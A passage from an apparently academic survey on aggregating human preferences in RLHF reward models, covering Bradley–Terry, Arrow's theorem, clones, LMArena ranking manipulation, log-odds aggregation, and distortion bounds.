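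Bradley–Terry satisfies Luce's axiom, often called IIA, which governs how fixed scores determine choices. Arrow's independence condition is about how several people's preferences are combined into a collective ranking. A reward model can satisfy Luce's axiom and still violate Arrow's condition, so the fact that Bradley–Terry "satisfies IIA" does not show that it escapes Arrow's theorem.

### Shared features can break the Pareto condition

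Everything so far assumed that each answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so adjusting it to fit one comparison changes its scores for other answers. This lets it score answers that no rater has seen, but it also removes a guarantee that holds when each answer has its own score.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are sums of fixed features with learned weights. They prove that a reward that minimises the logistic loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. It can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce one.

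*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a six-answer version of their construction. Three answers have the features A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). The other three are near-copies, A′ = (1.99, 1), B′ = (0.99, 1) and C′ = (−0.01, 0.02). Sixty per cent of raters value both features equally, with weights (1, 1). The rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second, with weights (−1, 0). Both groups prefer C′ to C, each by 0.01 on its own scale.

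But the model is fitted to all fifteen pairs at once. In twelve of them the first feature differs by about one or two units, and 60% of raters favour the answer with more of it. These pairs dominate the loss. The fitted weights are roughly 0.26 and 0.02, which gives C′ a score of about −0.002, just below C's score of 0. In the survey's simulation of this case, with noisy labels and 2,000 comparisons per pair, the linear fit ranked C above C′ in all thirty runs.

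The gap between the two scores is tiny, and the example was built to produce it, so it is little evidence of how often deployed reward models override a unanimous preference. It does show that the Pareto condition, which the unrestricted fit satisfies automatically, is no longer guaranteed. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result beyond linear rewards to richer classes. Ge and colleagues propose a different linear rule that fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time, and never puts an answer above one that everybody prefers to it.

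### Majority-vote labels

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, and the left side of the equation counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. Ranking answers by that count is called Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an unrestricted reward fitted to such labels ranks answers by this rule. They also show that this ranking meets the Pareto condition and puts first any answer that beats all others by majority. In the five-rater example, B beats two rivals, R beats one and G beats none, so B now ranks above R, and it still does if we remove G.

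Independence still fails in general. It is not among the four properties Xiao and colleagues test, and a majority cycle is enough to break it. In the three-rater cycle over A, B and C, each answer beats one rival, so all three tie. If the raters then move B in the way that broke the Borda count's tie, B beats two rivals, C beats one and A beats none. C now ranks above A, although no rater changed their order of the two.

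When majority preferences have no cycles or ties, Copeland's rule ranks each pair as the majority does, so the ranking of a pair depends only on votes about that pair. With majority labels, independence can therefore fail only when majority preferences are cyclic or tied. This is an improvement on Borda, which violates independence even when majority preferences are consistent.

Xiao and colleagues add that much ordinary RLHF already works this way, because paying two people to judge the same pair doubles the cost. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1 and the same theorem applies. They suggest this explains why RLHF performs well despite its poor theoretical record. But a single label records one rater's opinion, not the majority's, which weakens the argument. If one of the five raters is drawn at random to compare R with B, the label has a 40% chance of favouring R.

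The fitted reward can also fail to reflect a unanimous preference. Suppose we draw a rater separately for each of the three pairs. With probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the labels put R over G, G over B and B over R. Each answer then has one win, so the fit gives all three the same score, even though all five raters prefer R to G.

Another common procedure gives one rater several answers to rank. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 description of its method, in which a rater received between four and nine answers to a prompt. If nobody else sees that prompt, an unrestricted reward reproduces this rater's ranking. Disagreements between raters then affect the fitted reward only through features their prompts share, and neither Borda's rule nor Copeland's describes that process exactly.

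### How common are cycles?

The value of majority labels depends on how often majority preferences form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. They then assume that each rater's ranking is drawn independently from a model in which some answers may be more likely than others to rank near the top. With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the probability that some answer beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

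These results probably overstate the problem for real raters, who share many standards, so their rankings are not independent. They also count a single cycle among hundreds of poor answers, which would hardly matter to a model that gives only the best answers.

A cycle also prevents an exact fit to the pooled win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3·ln 2, about 2.08, but the score differences that should match them must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

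Dong and colleagues point out that the reward model's features determine which cycles arise. If the features are too crude to distinguish two of the three answers in a cycle, the model treats those two as the same option. This removes the cycle but loses the information about how the two answers differ. Richer features recover that information but expose more cycles. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

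### Near-duplicates and crowded leaderboards

Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In the five-rater example, G is a clone of R because both groups place it directly below R. Adding G lifts R past B. The same can happen in RLHF, where the answers often come from a language model that produces many versions of the same few ideas.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores from the standard fit, however similar the two answers are. In their demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers gave its highest average score to those about romance. After the researchers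 added near-duplicates, answers about art scored highest on average.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-duplicates then split one weight between them. In the Paris test, this kept the average score of each topic roughly constant. But the developer must choose how to measure closeness, and the method discounts only answers that resemble each other. If G occupied the same place in everyone's ranking but read nothing like R, it would still influence the order of R and B. Robustness to clones is therefore a much weaker property than Arrow's independence.

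These effects have been estimated using real votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recomputed the ranking from more than 100,000 of these votes, covering 55 models, after adding up to ten copies of whichever other model most helped a chosen target. They assumed that each copy would have the same record as its original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. When they also added comparisons on prompts that suited the target, the largest gain rose to 45 places.

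Which models are entered can affect the ranking even if nobody cheats. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's family of models from the data, the remaining models changed order, some by as many as four places. Part of this was noise, because removing the same number of votes at random also moved models. But for 38% of the models whose removal they tested, the effect on some other model's rank was larger than random removal could produce. The number of added entries or votes needed to move a model grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset, so LMArena's main text leaderboard, with over five million votes, would be harder to shift.

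Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving less weight to wins by models that lose most of their contests. With this change, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

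## A separate Bradley–Terry scale for each rater, then a sum

Once a developer has pooled everyone's choices, one rater's wavering looks the same as a disagreement between two raters. A more promising version of the probabilistic argument models each rater separately. The developer estimates how often each rater would pick each answer if shown the same pair repeatedly, converts those probabilities into log-odds, and then adds the log-odds across raters.

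### The rule and its properties

Let pᵢ(x, y) be the probability that rater i picks answer x over answer y, and let ℓᵢ(x, y) be the log-odds of that choice. The log-odds are positive if the rater usually picks x and negative if she usually picks y. The rule ranks x above y when the sum of ℓᵢ(x, y) over all raters is positive, and ties them when the sum is zero.

Suppose every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, each with her own scores sᵢ. Then ℓᵢ(x, y) = sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y), so the sum equals S(x) − S(y), where S(x) is the total of the raters' scores for x. Ranking answers by S gives a complete and transitive order. If every rater picks x over y more than half the time, every term in the sum is positive, so x ranks above y, as the Pareto condition requires. No rater is a dictator, because log-odds have no upper limit and the other raters' preferences can always be strong enough to outweigh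 hers. The ranking of x and y depends only on the raters' choice probabilities for x and y.

The pooled fit lacked this last property. In the example with five raters, it reversed the order of R and B when some raters moved G. With separate scales, a rater's score for G does not affect the comparison of R with B.

The rule still violates Arrow's independence condition, as sums of utilities do. Suppose rater 1 picks A over B 88% of the time and rater 2 picks B over A 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. If rater 1 instead picks A only 60% of the time, her log-odds fall to 0.41 and B ranks first, although neither rater has changed which answer they prefer. The rule avoids Arrow's theorem by replacing his independence condition with a weaker one about choice probabilities.

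Sen's theorem does not apply either. It assumes that rescaling one person's utilities changes nothing about that person. Under Bradley–Terry, doubling rater 2's scores would raise her chance of picking B from 73% to 88%, which we could observe. The noise in her choices therefore fixes the unit of her scale, which is the score gap at which she picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

The rule keeps every property listed above if we multiply each rater's log-odds by any positive weight, so nothing so far shows that one rater's unit should count as much as another's. Equal weights need a further requirement, such as that the group ranking stays the same when two raters swap their entire choice records. This requirement treats raters equally, but it also treats equal choice probabilities as equally important preferences.

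### Raters who do not follow Bradley–Terry

The guarantee of a transitive ranking depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. As with pooled win rates, scores can match a rater's log-odds only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that this condition is also sufficient. A rater can break it and still have transitive preferences. In the table, rater 1 picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. Rater 2 follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

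| Log-odds | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Rater 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C, and rater 2 prefers C to B and B to A, but the sums put A above B, B above C and C above A.

A developer can avoid this by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to each rater separately and then adding them. That always gives a ranking, but each rater's fitted gap between two answers now depends on her choices about other answers, so independence fails again. The fitted scores can even get a single rater's order wrong. Xing constructs a case in which a rater picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. She prefers A to both B and C, but the fitted scores put B first because they follow total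 win rates, which are 1.28 for B and 1.20 for A.

Little is known about how far real raters depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Xing tested 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, and found more cyclic structure than chance would produce. The misfit was small, since the best single set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. But these votes came from many people and many prompts, and a good fit to pooled votes doesn't show that each person follows Bradley–Terry.

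### Steadiness and strength of preference

Suppose from here on that every rater does follow the model. We can then write her choice probabilities as

pᵢ(x, y) = σ(βᵢ · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))),

where σ is the logistic function, uᵢ is the rater's utility, and βᵢ is her steadiness, meaning how reliably she acts on a utility difference of a given size. Her log-odds equal βᵢ · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)), and her choices reveal only this product.

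In the earlier example, rater 1 chooses A with log-odds of 2, and rater 2 chooses B with log-odds of 1. If both have a steadiness of 1, their utility differences are also 2 and 1, so A has the larger total utility. If rater 2 is instead three times as noisy, with a steadiness of one third, her utility difference must be 3, because 3 × ⅓ = 1. B then has the larger total utility, by 3 to 2. The choice probabilities are 88% and 73% in both cases, so we could not tell the cases apart by collecting more choices.

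Xing proves a more general result for a model in which a rater's log-odds for a pair are η + βΔ. Here Δ is how much better one answer is by the rater's considered judgement, β is how much attention she gives the comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the one in a familiar format. Any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. Even if we rule out defaults, any rewards that give the higher reward to the answer chosen more often in each pair still fit, given suitable levels of attention. A larger reward model or more choices of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity, because the choice probabilities depend only on the sum η + βΔ.

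The two-rater example is a milder case because it allows no defaults and gives each rater one fixed steadiness for all comparisons. Under those restrictions, we can recover the relative sizes of the gaps between a single rater's utilities. But we still can't recover the conversion rate between raters, which we need to add their utilities.

### Very steady raters

Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 100%, so the rule gives very consistent raters a lot of influence. If one rater picks A over B 99% of the time and ten others each pick B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 4.60 for A and 10 × 0.405 = 4.05 for B. A wins, and B would need twelve such raters to win.

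This result also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that an older model, proposed by L. L. Thurstone in 1927, uses the normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic. In a Thurstone model with equal noise for everyone, a 99% choice gives a score gap of 2.33 and a 60% choice gives a gap of 0.253. The ten raters' gaps then total 2.53, which is more than 2.33, so B wins. A developer would need a lot of data to distinguish the two curves, which differ most in the tails, where the steadiest raters are.

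A rater who always picks the same answer has infinite log-odds. If two such raters disagree, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The rule therefore gives no answer when seven raters always pick a and three always pick b, which is the kind of fixed disagreement that Arrow's theorem is about. Sun and colleagues describe a common justification of Bradley–Terry in which every annotator has a fixed bias and chooses without randomness, and the choice probabilities describe only how biases vary across the population. On that reading, each rater's choices contain no randomness from which to estimate a separate scale.

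In practice a developer sees a finite number of choices and needs a correction to keep the estimates finite. A standard correction adds half a win to each side. A rater who picks A ten times out of ten then gets log-odds of ln(10.5/0.5), about 3.0, and one who picks it a hundred times out of a hundred gets 5.3. Both were perfectly consistent, but the second has more influence because she answered more often. Estimates for nearly consistent raters are also imprecise. After a hundred showings of one pair to a rater whose true rate is 99%, the standard error of her log-odds is about 1, which is larger than the margin by which A beat B above. A person who sees the same pair a hundred times will also probably remember her earlier answers.

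Language models used as raters don't need to repeat comparisons, because a developer can read their choice probabilities directly. But the unit of each model's scale then depends on a setting called the temperature. A model's log-odds between the labels (A) and (B) equal the difference between two internal scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. If several models act as raters, whoever sets their temperatures therefore also sets their relative weights in the sum.

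### The case for noise as a unit

Measuring utility by choice probabilities is an established approach. If someone picks w over x more reliably than she picks y over z, it seems natural to infer that w and x differ more in utility for her. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave conditions under which this inference is consistent. The main condition is that if w beats x at least as reliably as y beats z, then w beats y at least as reliably as x beats z. With a continuity assumption, this yields a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities.

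Debreu's conditions don't require a logistic curve, so they don't fix the unit. The resulting function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, and Sen's theorem relies on this freedom. Luce's choice axiom of 1959 is stricter and leads to Bradley–Terry, in which the size of a score difference has a fixed meaning. The common unit in the log-odds sum therefore comes from assuming the same logistic curve, with the same spread, for every rater. Sun and colleagues note that the spread of the noise can be absorbed into the utility values. This is harmless with a single scale, but it changes the sum if raters have different spreads.

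Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this approach through the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who opposed the view among economists that choices reveal only an order of preference. They distinguish two readings of the randomness in choice. Luce and Suppes place it in the act of choosing, while others place it in the causes of choice, including the preferences themselves. This matters for aggregation because, if a rater's preference changes with her mood, picking A 88% of the time shows how often she prefers A but not by how much. A rater with a slight but constant preference would pick A every time and count for more in the sum. Baccelli and Mongin also find it unclear whether Suppes thought that choice probabilities measure differences in preference, although he clearly thought that choices between gambles do.

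Supporters convert each person's scale to a common unit using Francis Edgeworth's 1881 idea that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz developed a version for social choice in 1952, and Yew-Kwang Ng derived a sum of utilities from it in 1975. In psychology, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects with a set probability, usually 75%. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75% choice rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. Every rater's just-noticeable difference is then about 1.10 units on her own log-odds scale, so adding log-odds amounts to counting just-noticeable differences.

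Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this way of counting from a single axiom. They assume that person i prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) exceeds a threshold δᵢ, and that society has its own threshold, δ₀. Their axiom, Consistency, requires society to prefer a change that affects only one person's goods if and only if that person prefers it.

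The weighted sum follows mainly from the "only if" part. If person i's utility rises by exactly δᵢ, she is on the verge of noticing. Society must then be on the verge of noticing too, so its utility has risen by exactly δ₀. This holds for every person, whatever the others have, so each just-noticeable gain adds the same amount to society's utility. Across outcomes that differ by whole numbers of such steps, society's utility is a constant plus the sum of (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ. Argenziano and Gilboa summarise the principle as "one person, one jnd". They argue that it matches common moral intuitions, for example that a parking space near the door should go to a disabled driver, who notices every extra hundred metres, rather than to someone who would barely notice the walk.

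The derivation does not carry over directly to a shared language model. Ng notes that Consistency is compelling only if people care solely about their own goods and there are no public goods. An answer from a shared model is closer to a public good, since every rater judges the same text, which usually can't be changed for just one of them. Ng proposes holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods, but he concedes that choice data alone are then not enough. For human feedback, we would need pairs of answers that everyone except one rater values equally. A choice rate of 50% would identify such pairs if Bradley–Terry held, but in Xing's model that rate might also mean that the rater did not notice an important difference.

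### What else the noise can measure

The argument for equal just-noticeable differences assumes that a person who discriminates more finely also has more at stake. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, gives a counterexample. John can tell two portions of ice cream apart if they differ by a fortieth of an ounce, and Jake can do so at an eightieth. If each just-noticeable difference counts as one unit, an extra ounce is worth 40 units to John and 80 to Jake. But Jake may have a more sensitive palate and not care much about ice cream.

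Pearce argues that the problem remains even if the unit comes from preferences and not from perception. A Jake who didn't care at all would choose at random and receive no weight, but a Jake who cares very slightly still picks the larger portion whenever he can tell which it is, so he still gets twice as many units as John. Similarly, a rater with a mild taste for short answers may follow it on every comparison, because length is easy to see, while a rater who strongly objects to false medical advice often fails to spot it. The log-odds sum would then give brevity more weight than accuracy.

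Such differences can be large even in a task with no conflict of values. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known and the same for everyone. The slope relating log-odds to the gap, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. With a gap of one step and no default, those slopes give correct choices 61% and 94% of the time. Adding log-odds would give the second participant six times the influence of the first, although the true gap was the same for both.

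As Xing says, these slopes combine attention, effort and sharpness of vision, and judging angles differs from judging answers. Defaults also appeared in this experiment. At a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of true difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already inclined to pick.

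Weighting raters by their reliability is sometimes right. Suppose that one of two answers, A or B, is factually correct, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that raters make independent errors. One rater who is right 99% of the time votes for A, and ten who are right 60% of the time vote for B. The odds that A is correct are then 99 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1. The logarithm of those odds is 4.60 − 4.05, the same margin by which A won earlier. But if raters disagree about what they want from a model, one person's reliability is no reason to give ten others less weight.

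Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a related difficulty. Their principle gives a fine wine to a connoisseur, who perceives many just-noticeable differences between it and an ordinary one, rather than to a layperson, who perceives few. That seems unfair, particularly if the connoisseur learned to taste the difference by being rich enough to drink good wine. They propose counting future differences too, since giving the layperson some good wine now may educate her palate. This may work for wine, but a developer would have to predict how raters' discernment would change with practice.

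Response times offer some evidence beyond the choices. In the experiment with the bars, responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A quick choice therefore suggests a large difference, which a single choice without its timing barely indicates. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on this kind of signal. It compares response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own comparisons, because some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry fit.

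This precaution also limits how much response times can help with aggregation. Sorting one rater's comparisons by speed may show that she cares more about A over B than about C over D, but not whether she cares more than another rater does. Comparing speeds across raters would require assuming that equal times mean equally strong preferences, which is no easier to defend than assuming that equal log-odds do.

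### Reward models for separate raters and groups

Several methods for training language models already give each person or group a separate reward. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), rater n's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, with personal weights θₙ. Her choices follow Bradley–Terry with the noise scale fixed at 1. The method takes a weighted average of the θₙ, with a planner choosing how much each rater counts, and finds the model behaviour that maximises the resulting total utility.

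Because answers share features, a developer can estimate θₙ from comparisons of many different pairs without repeating any. But with the noise scale fixed at 1, the length of θₙ reflects both how much the rater cares and how consistently she chooses. If she becomes three times as noisy and her values stay the same, her estimated θₙ shrinks to a third of its length, and so does her influence on the average. If some weighting of the features predicts all her choices perfectly, the best-fitting θₙ grows without limit unless a penalty or cap restricts its length. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums by Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the relative weights.

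Park and colleagues (2024) fit separate rewards to individuals or to clusters of similar people, and consider both averaging the rewards and favouring whoever is worst off. Shirali and colleagues (2025) divide raters into types, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and aim for the average reward across types. Both use the standard logistic curve for everyone, so they too treat a unit of log-odds as equally important for every rater.

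When a reward is fitted to a group, its unit also depends on how far the members agree. Suppose all the members of one group slightly prefer A and pick it 99% of the time. In another group everyone cares a great deal, but 60% favour B and 40% favour A. The fitted gaps are 4.60 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. The difference reflects agreement within the groups and is a poor measure of how much anyone has at stake.

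Rules that protect the worst-off person or group need still more information, because they compare reward levels and Bradley–Terry determines only differences. Examples are Park and colleagues' version and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward among several groups. Suppose the first group scores A at 2 and B at 0, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 1. Adding 3 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which answer the rule picks. If we add 3 to the first group's scores, the second group has the lower score under either answer, so the rule picks B. If we add 3 to the second group's scores instead, the first group has the lower score under either answer, so the rule picks A. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero, for example by giving some reference answer a score of 0 for every group, and that choice can decide the outcome.

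We could instead discard the noise unit and rescale every rater's scores to the same range. A steady rater then no longer gains influence from steadiness alone, but the ranking of two answers again depends on a third. Suppose rater 1 scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and −6, and rater 2 scores them at 0, 1 and −1. After we rescale both to a range of 1, rater 1's gap for A over B is 0.25 and rater 2's gap for B over A is 0.5, so B ranks above A. If rater 1 raises C to 1, her range shrinks from 8 to 2 and her rescaled gap grows to 1. A now ranks above B, although no rater's choices between A and B have changed.

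A developer could also try to measure steadiness separately, by giving all raters test comparisons with a known right answer and a known gap, like the rotated bars, and dividing each rater's log-odds by her slope on those items. This would correct for general carelessness, but it would work only if people are as steady when they judge values as when they judge the test items. A rater who skims arithmetic may read a question about religion with great care. Even after a perfect correction, each rater's preferences would be in her own utility units, and the developer would still have to decide how those units compare.

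## What pooled win rates reveal about average welfare

If a developer has settled how the raters' units compare and can assume that every rater is equally steady, adding utilities is a legitimate way to rank answers. The developer still has to estimate the sums, which is difficult with the usual data. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically collect comparisons without recording who made them, so a rater may contribute no more than one anonymous choice. A separate scale can't be fitted to a single choice, so the developer has only the pooled win rate of each pair.

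### Two populations with the same win rate

A rater whose utility for A exceeds her utility for B by Δ picks A with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. The table describes two populations of such raters.

| | Share of raters | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 80% | 1 | 73.1% |
| | 20% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Population 2 | 100% | 0.345 | 58.5% |

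In population 1, A wins 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 58.5% of comparisons. The average utility gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so B has the higher average utility. In population 2, A also wins 58.5% of comparisons, but there A has the higher average utility. Asking more raters would not show which option has the higher average utility, because both populations produce the same win rate.

The trouble comes from the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A utility gap of 1 raises the chance of picking the better answer from 50% to 73%. Another five units raise it to almost 100%, so larger gaps barely change it. If the minority in population 1 preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, A would still win 58.5% of comparisons, while the average utility gap would fall from −0.4 to −11.2.

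Averaging would be harmless if choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall a simple voting model with this property. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and she votes for an option with a probability equal to her utility for it. An option's expected number of votes is then its total utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any curve that is not straight, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities, even for one prompt with two answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that neither RLHF nor direct preference optimization can in general find the policy that maximises average utility, since anonymous comparisons do not determine that average.

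Near the middle, though, the logistic curve is almost straight. At a utility gap of half a unit, the true probability is 62.2% and the straight-line approximation is 62.5%. Pooled win rates therefore track average utility closely when everyone's preferences are mild, and less closely as the largest gaps grow.

### How much average utility can be lost

Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose because of this ambiguity. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while a rule with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion for elections in 2006. Dai and Fleisig proposed it for evaluating RLHF, although they expected it to need adapting.

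Gölz and colleagues worked out such an adaptation, in which each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and all raters have the same steadiness β. Each rater picks x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). If raters pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6. They use that figure as an illustration, not a measurement of real raters. Their bounds apply in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, so they include only the loss that more data cannot remove.

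| Rule | Distortion when β is large | Distortion at β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per rater | At least about β/2 | At least 2.34 |
| Maximal lotteries | About β/2 | 2.34 |
| Borda count | Between about β and order β² | Between 3.1 and 5.5 |

The exact value behind "about β/2" is

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No rule can guarantee less than D when there are many answers, as this example shows. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group picks the special answer 99% of the time, while the rest are slightly more likely to pick its rival, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0229 and every other answer has 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. Because every pair splits evenly, no rule can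 tell which answer is special, and with many answers a guess will almost always miss it.

A high ratio can come with a small loss. In this example the loss is only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can be much larger at a slightly lower ratio. If 38% of raters love the special answer and the other 62% value each of its rivals at 0.3, every pair again splits evenly. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.38 and each rival 0.19, so a rule that misses the special answer loses half of the achievable utility.

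### Bounding the curve with straight lines

The guarantees rest on replacing the logistic curve with straight lines, because averages pass through straight lines unchanged. For gaps between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βt) lies below its tangent at the middle, ½ + βLt with L = ¼. It lies above the chord that joins its value at t = 0 to its value at t = 1, which is ½ + βℓt with ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For negative gaps, the tangent and the chord change places. Since utilities are never negative and L is at least as large as ℓ, every rater satisfies

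(chance of picking x over y) − ½ ≤ β · (L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

Averaging both sides over the raters shows that the pooled win rate of x over y exceeds ½ by at most β · (L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U(x) is the average utility of x. So if x wins at least half its comparisons with y, its average utility is at least ℓ/L times that of y. The reciprocal, L/ℓ, equals D.

The proof for maximal lotteries uses this inequality only once. No other lottery beats a maximal lottery in expected majority margin, so a maximal lottery wins, in expectation, at least half of its comparisons against the answer with the highest average utility. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/D of that answer's, and the lower bound shows that no rule can guarantee more.

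The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count. The Borda winner does at least as well as the best answer against a typical rival, but it need not do well against the best answer itself. The proof therefore has to compare the winner with the average answer, and then the average answer with the best one. Each comparison introduces a factor of D, which gives D², or 5.5 at β = 4.6.

Some extra loss is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Gölz and colleagues construct three answers a, b and c, with nearly all comparisons involving b. Answer a ties with b and c narrowly beats b, so c gets the highest Borda count, even though a's average utility is about 3.1 times c's at β = 4.6. The same bounds apply to LMArena's ranking, whose top model could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked model.

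### Where noise helps

The developer would learn less about average welfare from pooled win rates if raters always picked the answer they preferred. Suppose 51% of raters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If every rater always picks her preferred answer, A wins 51% of comparisons, although B's average utility is 96 times A's. If choices are noisy, with β = 4.6, the majority picks A only 51% of the time because its members are nearly indifferent, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. B then wins 73% of comparisons.

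Without noise, the loss can also grow with the number of options, m. According to Gölz and colleagues, even when utilities are normalised, for example to add up to 1 for each voter, the best randomised rule has a distortion of at least order √m, and any rule that picks a single winner has at least order m². The Borda count's distortion is infinite. With Bradley–Terry noise, the bounds depend on β and not on m.

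This gives the probabilistic argument against Arrow's theorem some support. Pooled win rates from noisy raters contain more information than rankings but less than utilities. The gain depends on raters being noisy enough, since D falls to 1.08 at β = 1 but grows without limit as raters approach perfect consistency. However, finite-sample error grows as β shrinks, so the developer needs many more comparisons when raters are very noisy.

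The guarantees also depend on the model's assumptions about how utilities compare between people. Because all raters share the same β, equal choice probabilities imply equal utility gaps across raters. The shared utility ceiling of 1 limits how much any rater can gain or lose. If some raters could value an answer at 10 while β stayed at 4.6, the best possible guarantee would weaken from 2.34 to about 23.

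Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it also requires a zero point that has absolute meaning and is the same for everyone. Adding 1 to all utilities in the 2.3% example changes nobody's choices but lowers the ratio from 2.34 to 1.01. Ranking answers by total utility assumes less comparability, because it requires only a common unit.

### Staying close to a reference model

So far the rule could choose any answer, but in practice training keeps the model close to the one it started from, called the reference model. Gölz and colleagues limit how far each method can move from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over answers, and compare the result with the best policy under the same limit. A method that would pick a good answer without this limit may make poor use of the divergence it is allowed.

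Suppose β = 4.6 and there are three answers, a, b and c. 95% of raters value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Answer c is the best, but the reference model almost never produces it, and the budget is too small to change that. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.21, and b, with 0.05. Raters prefer a to b in 70% of direct comparisons.

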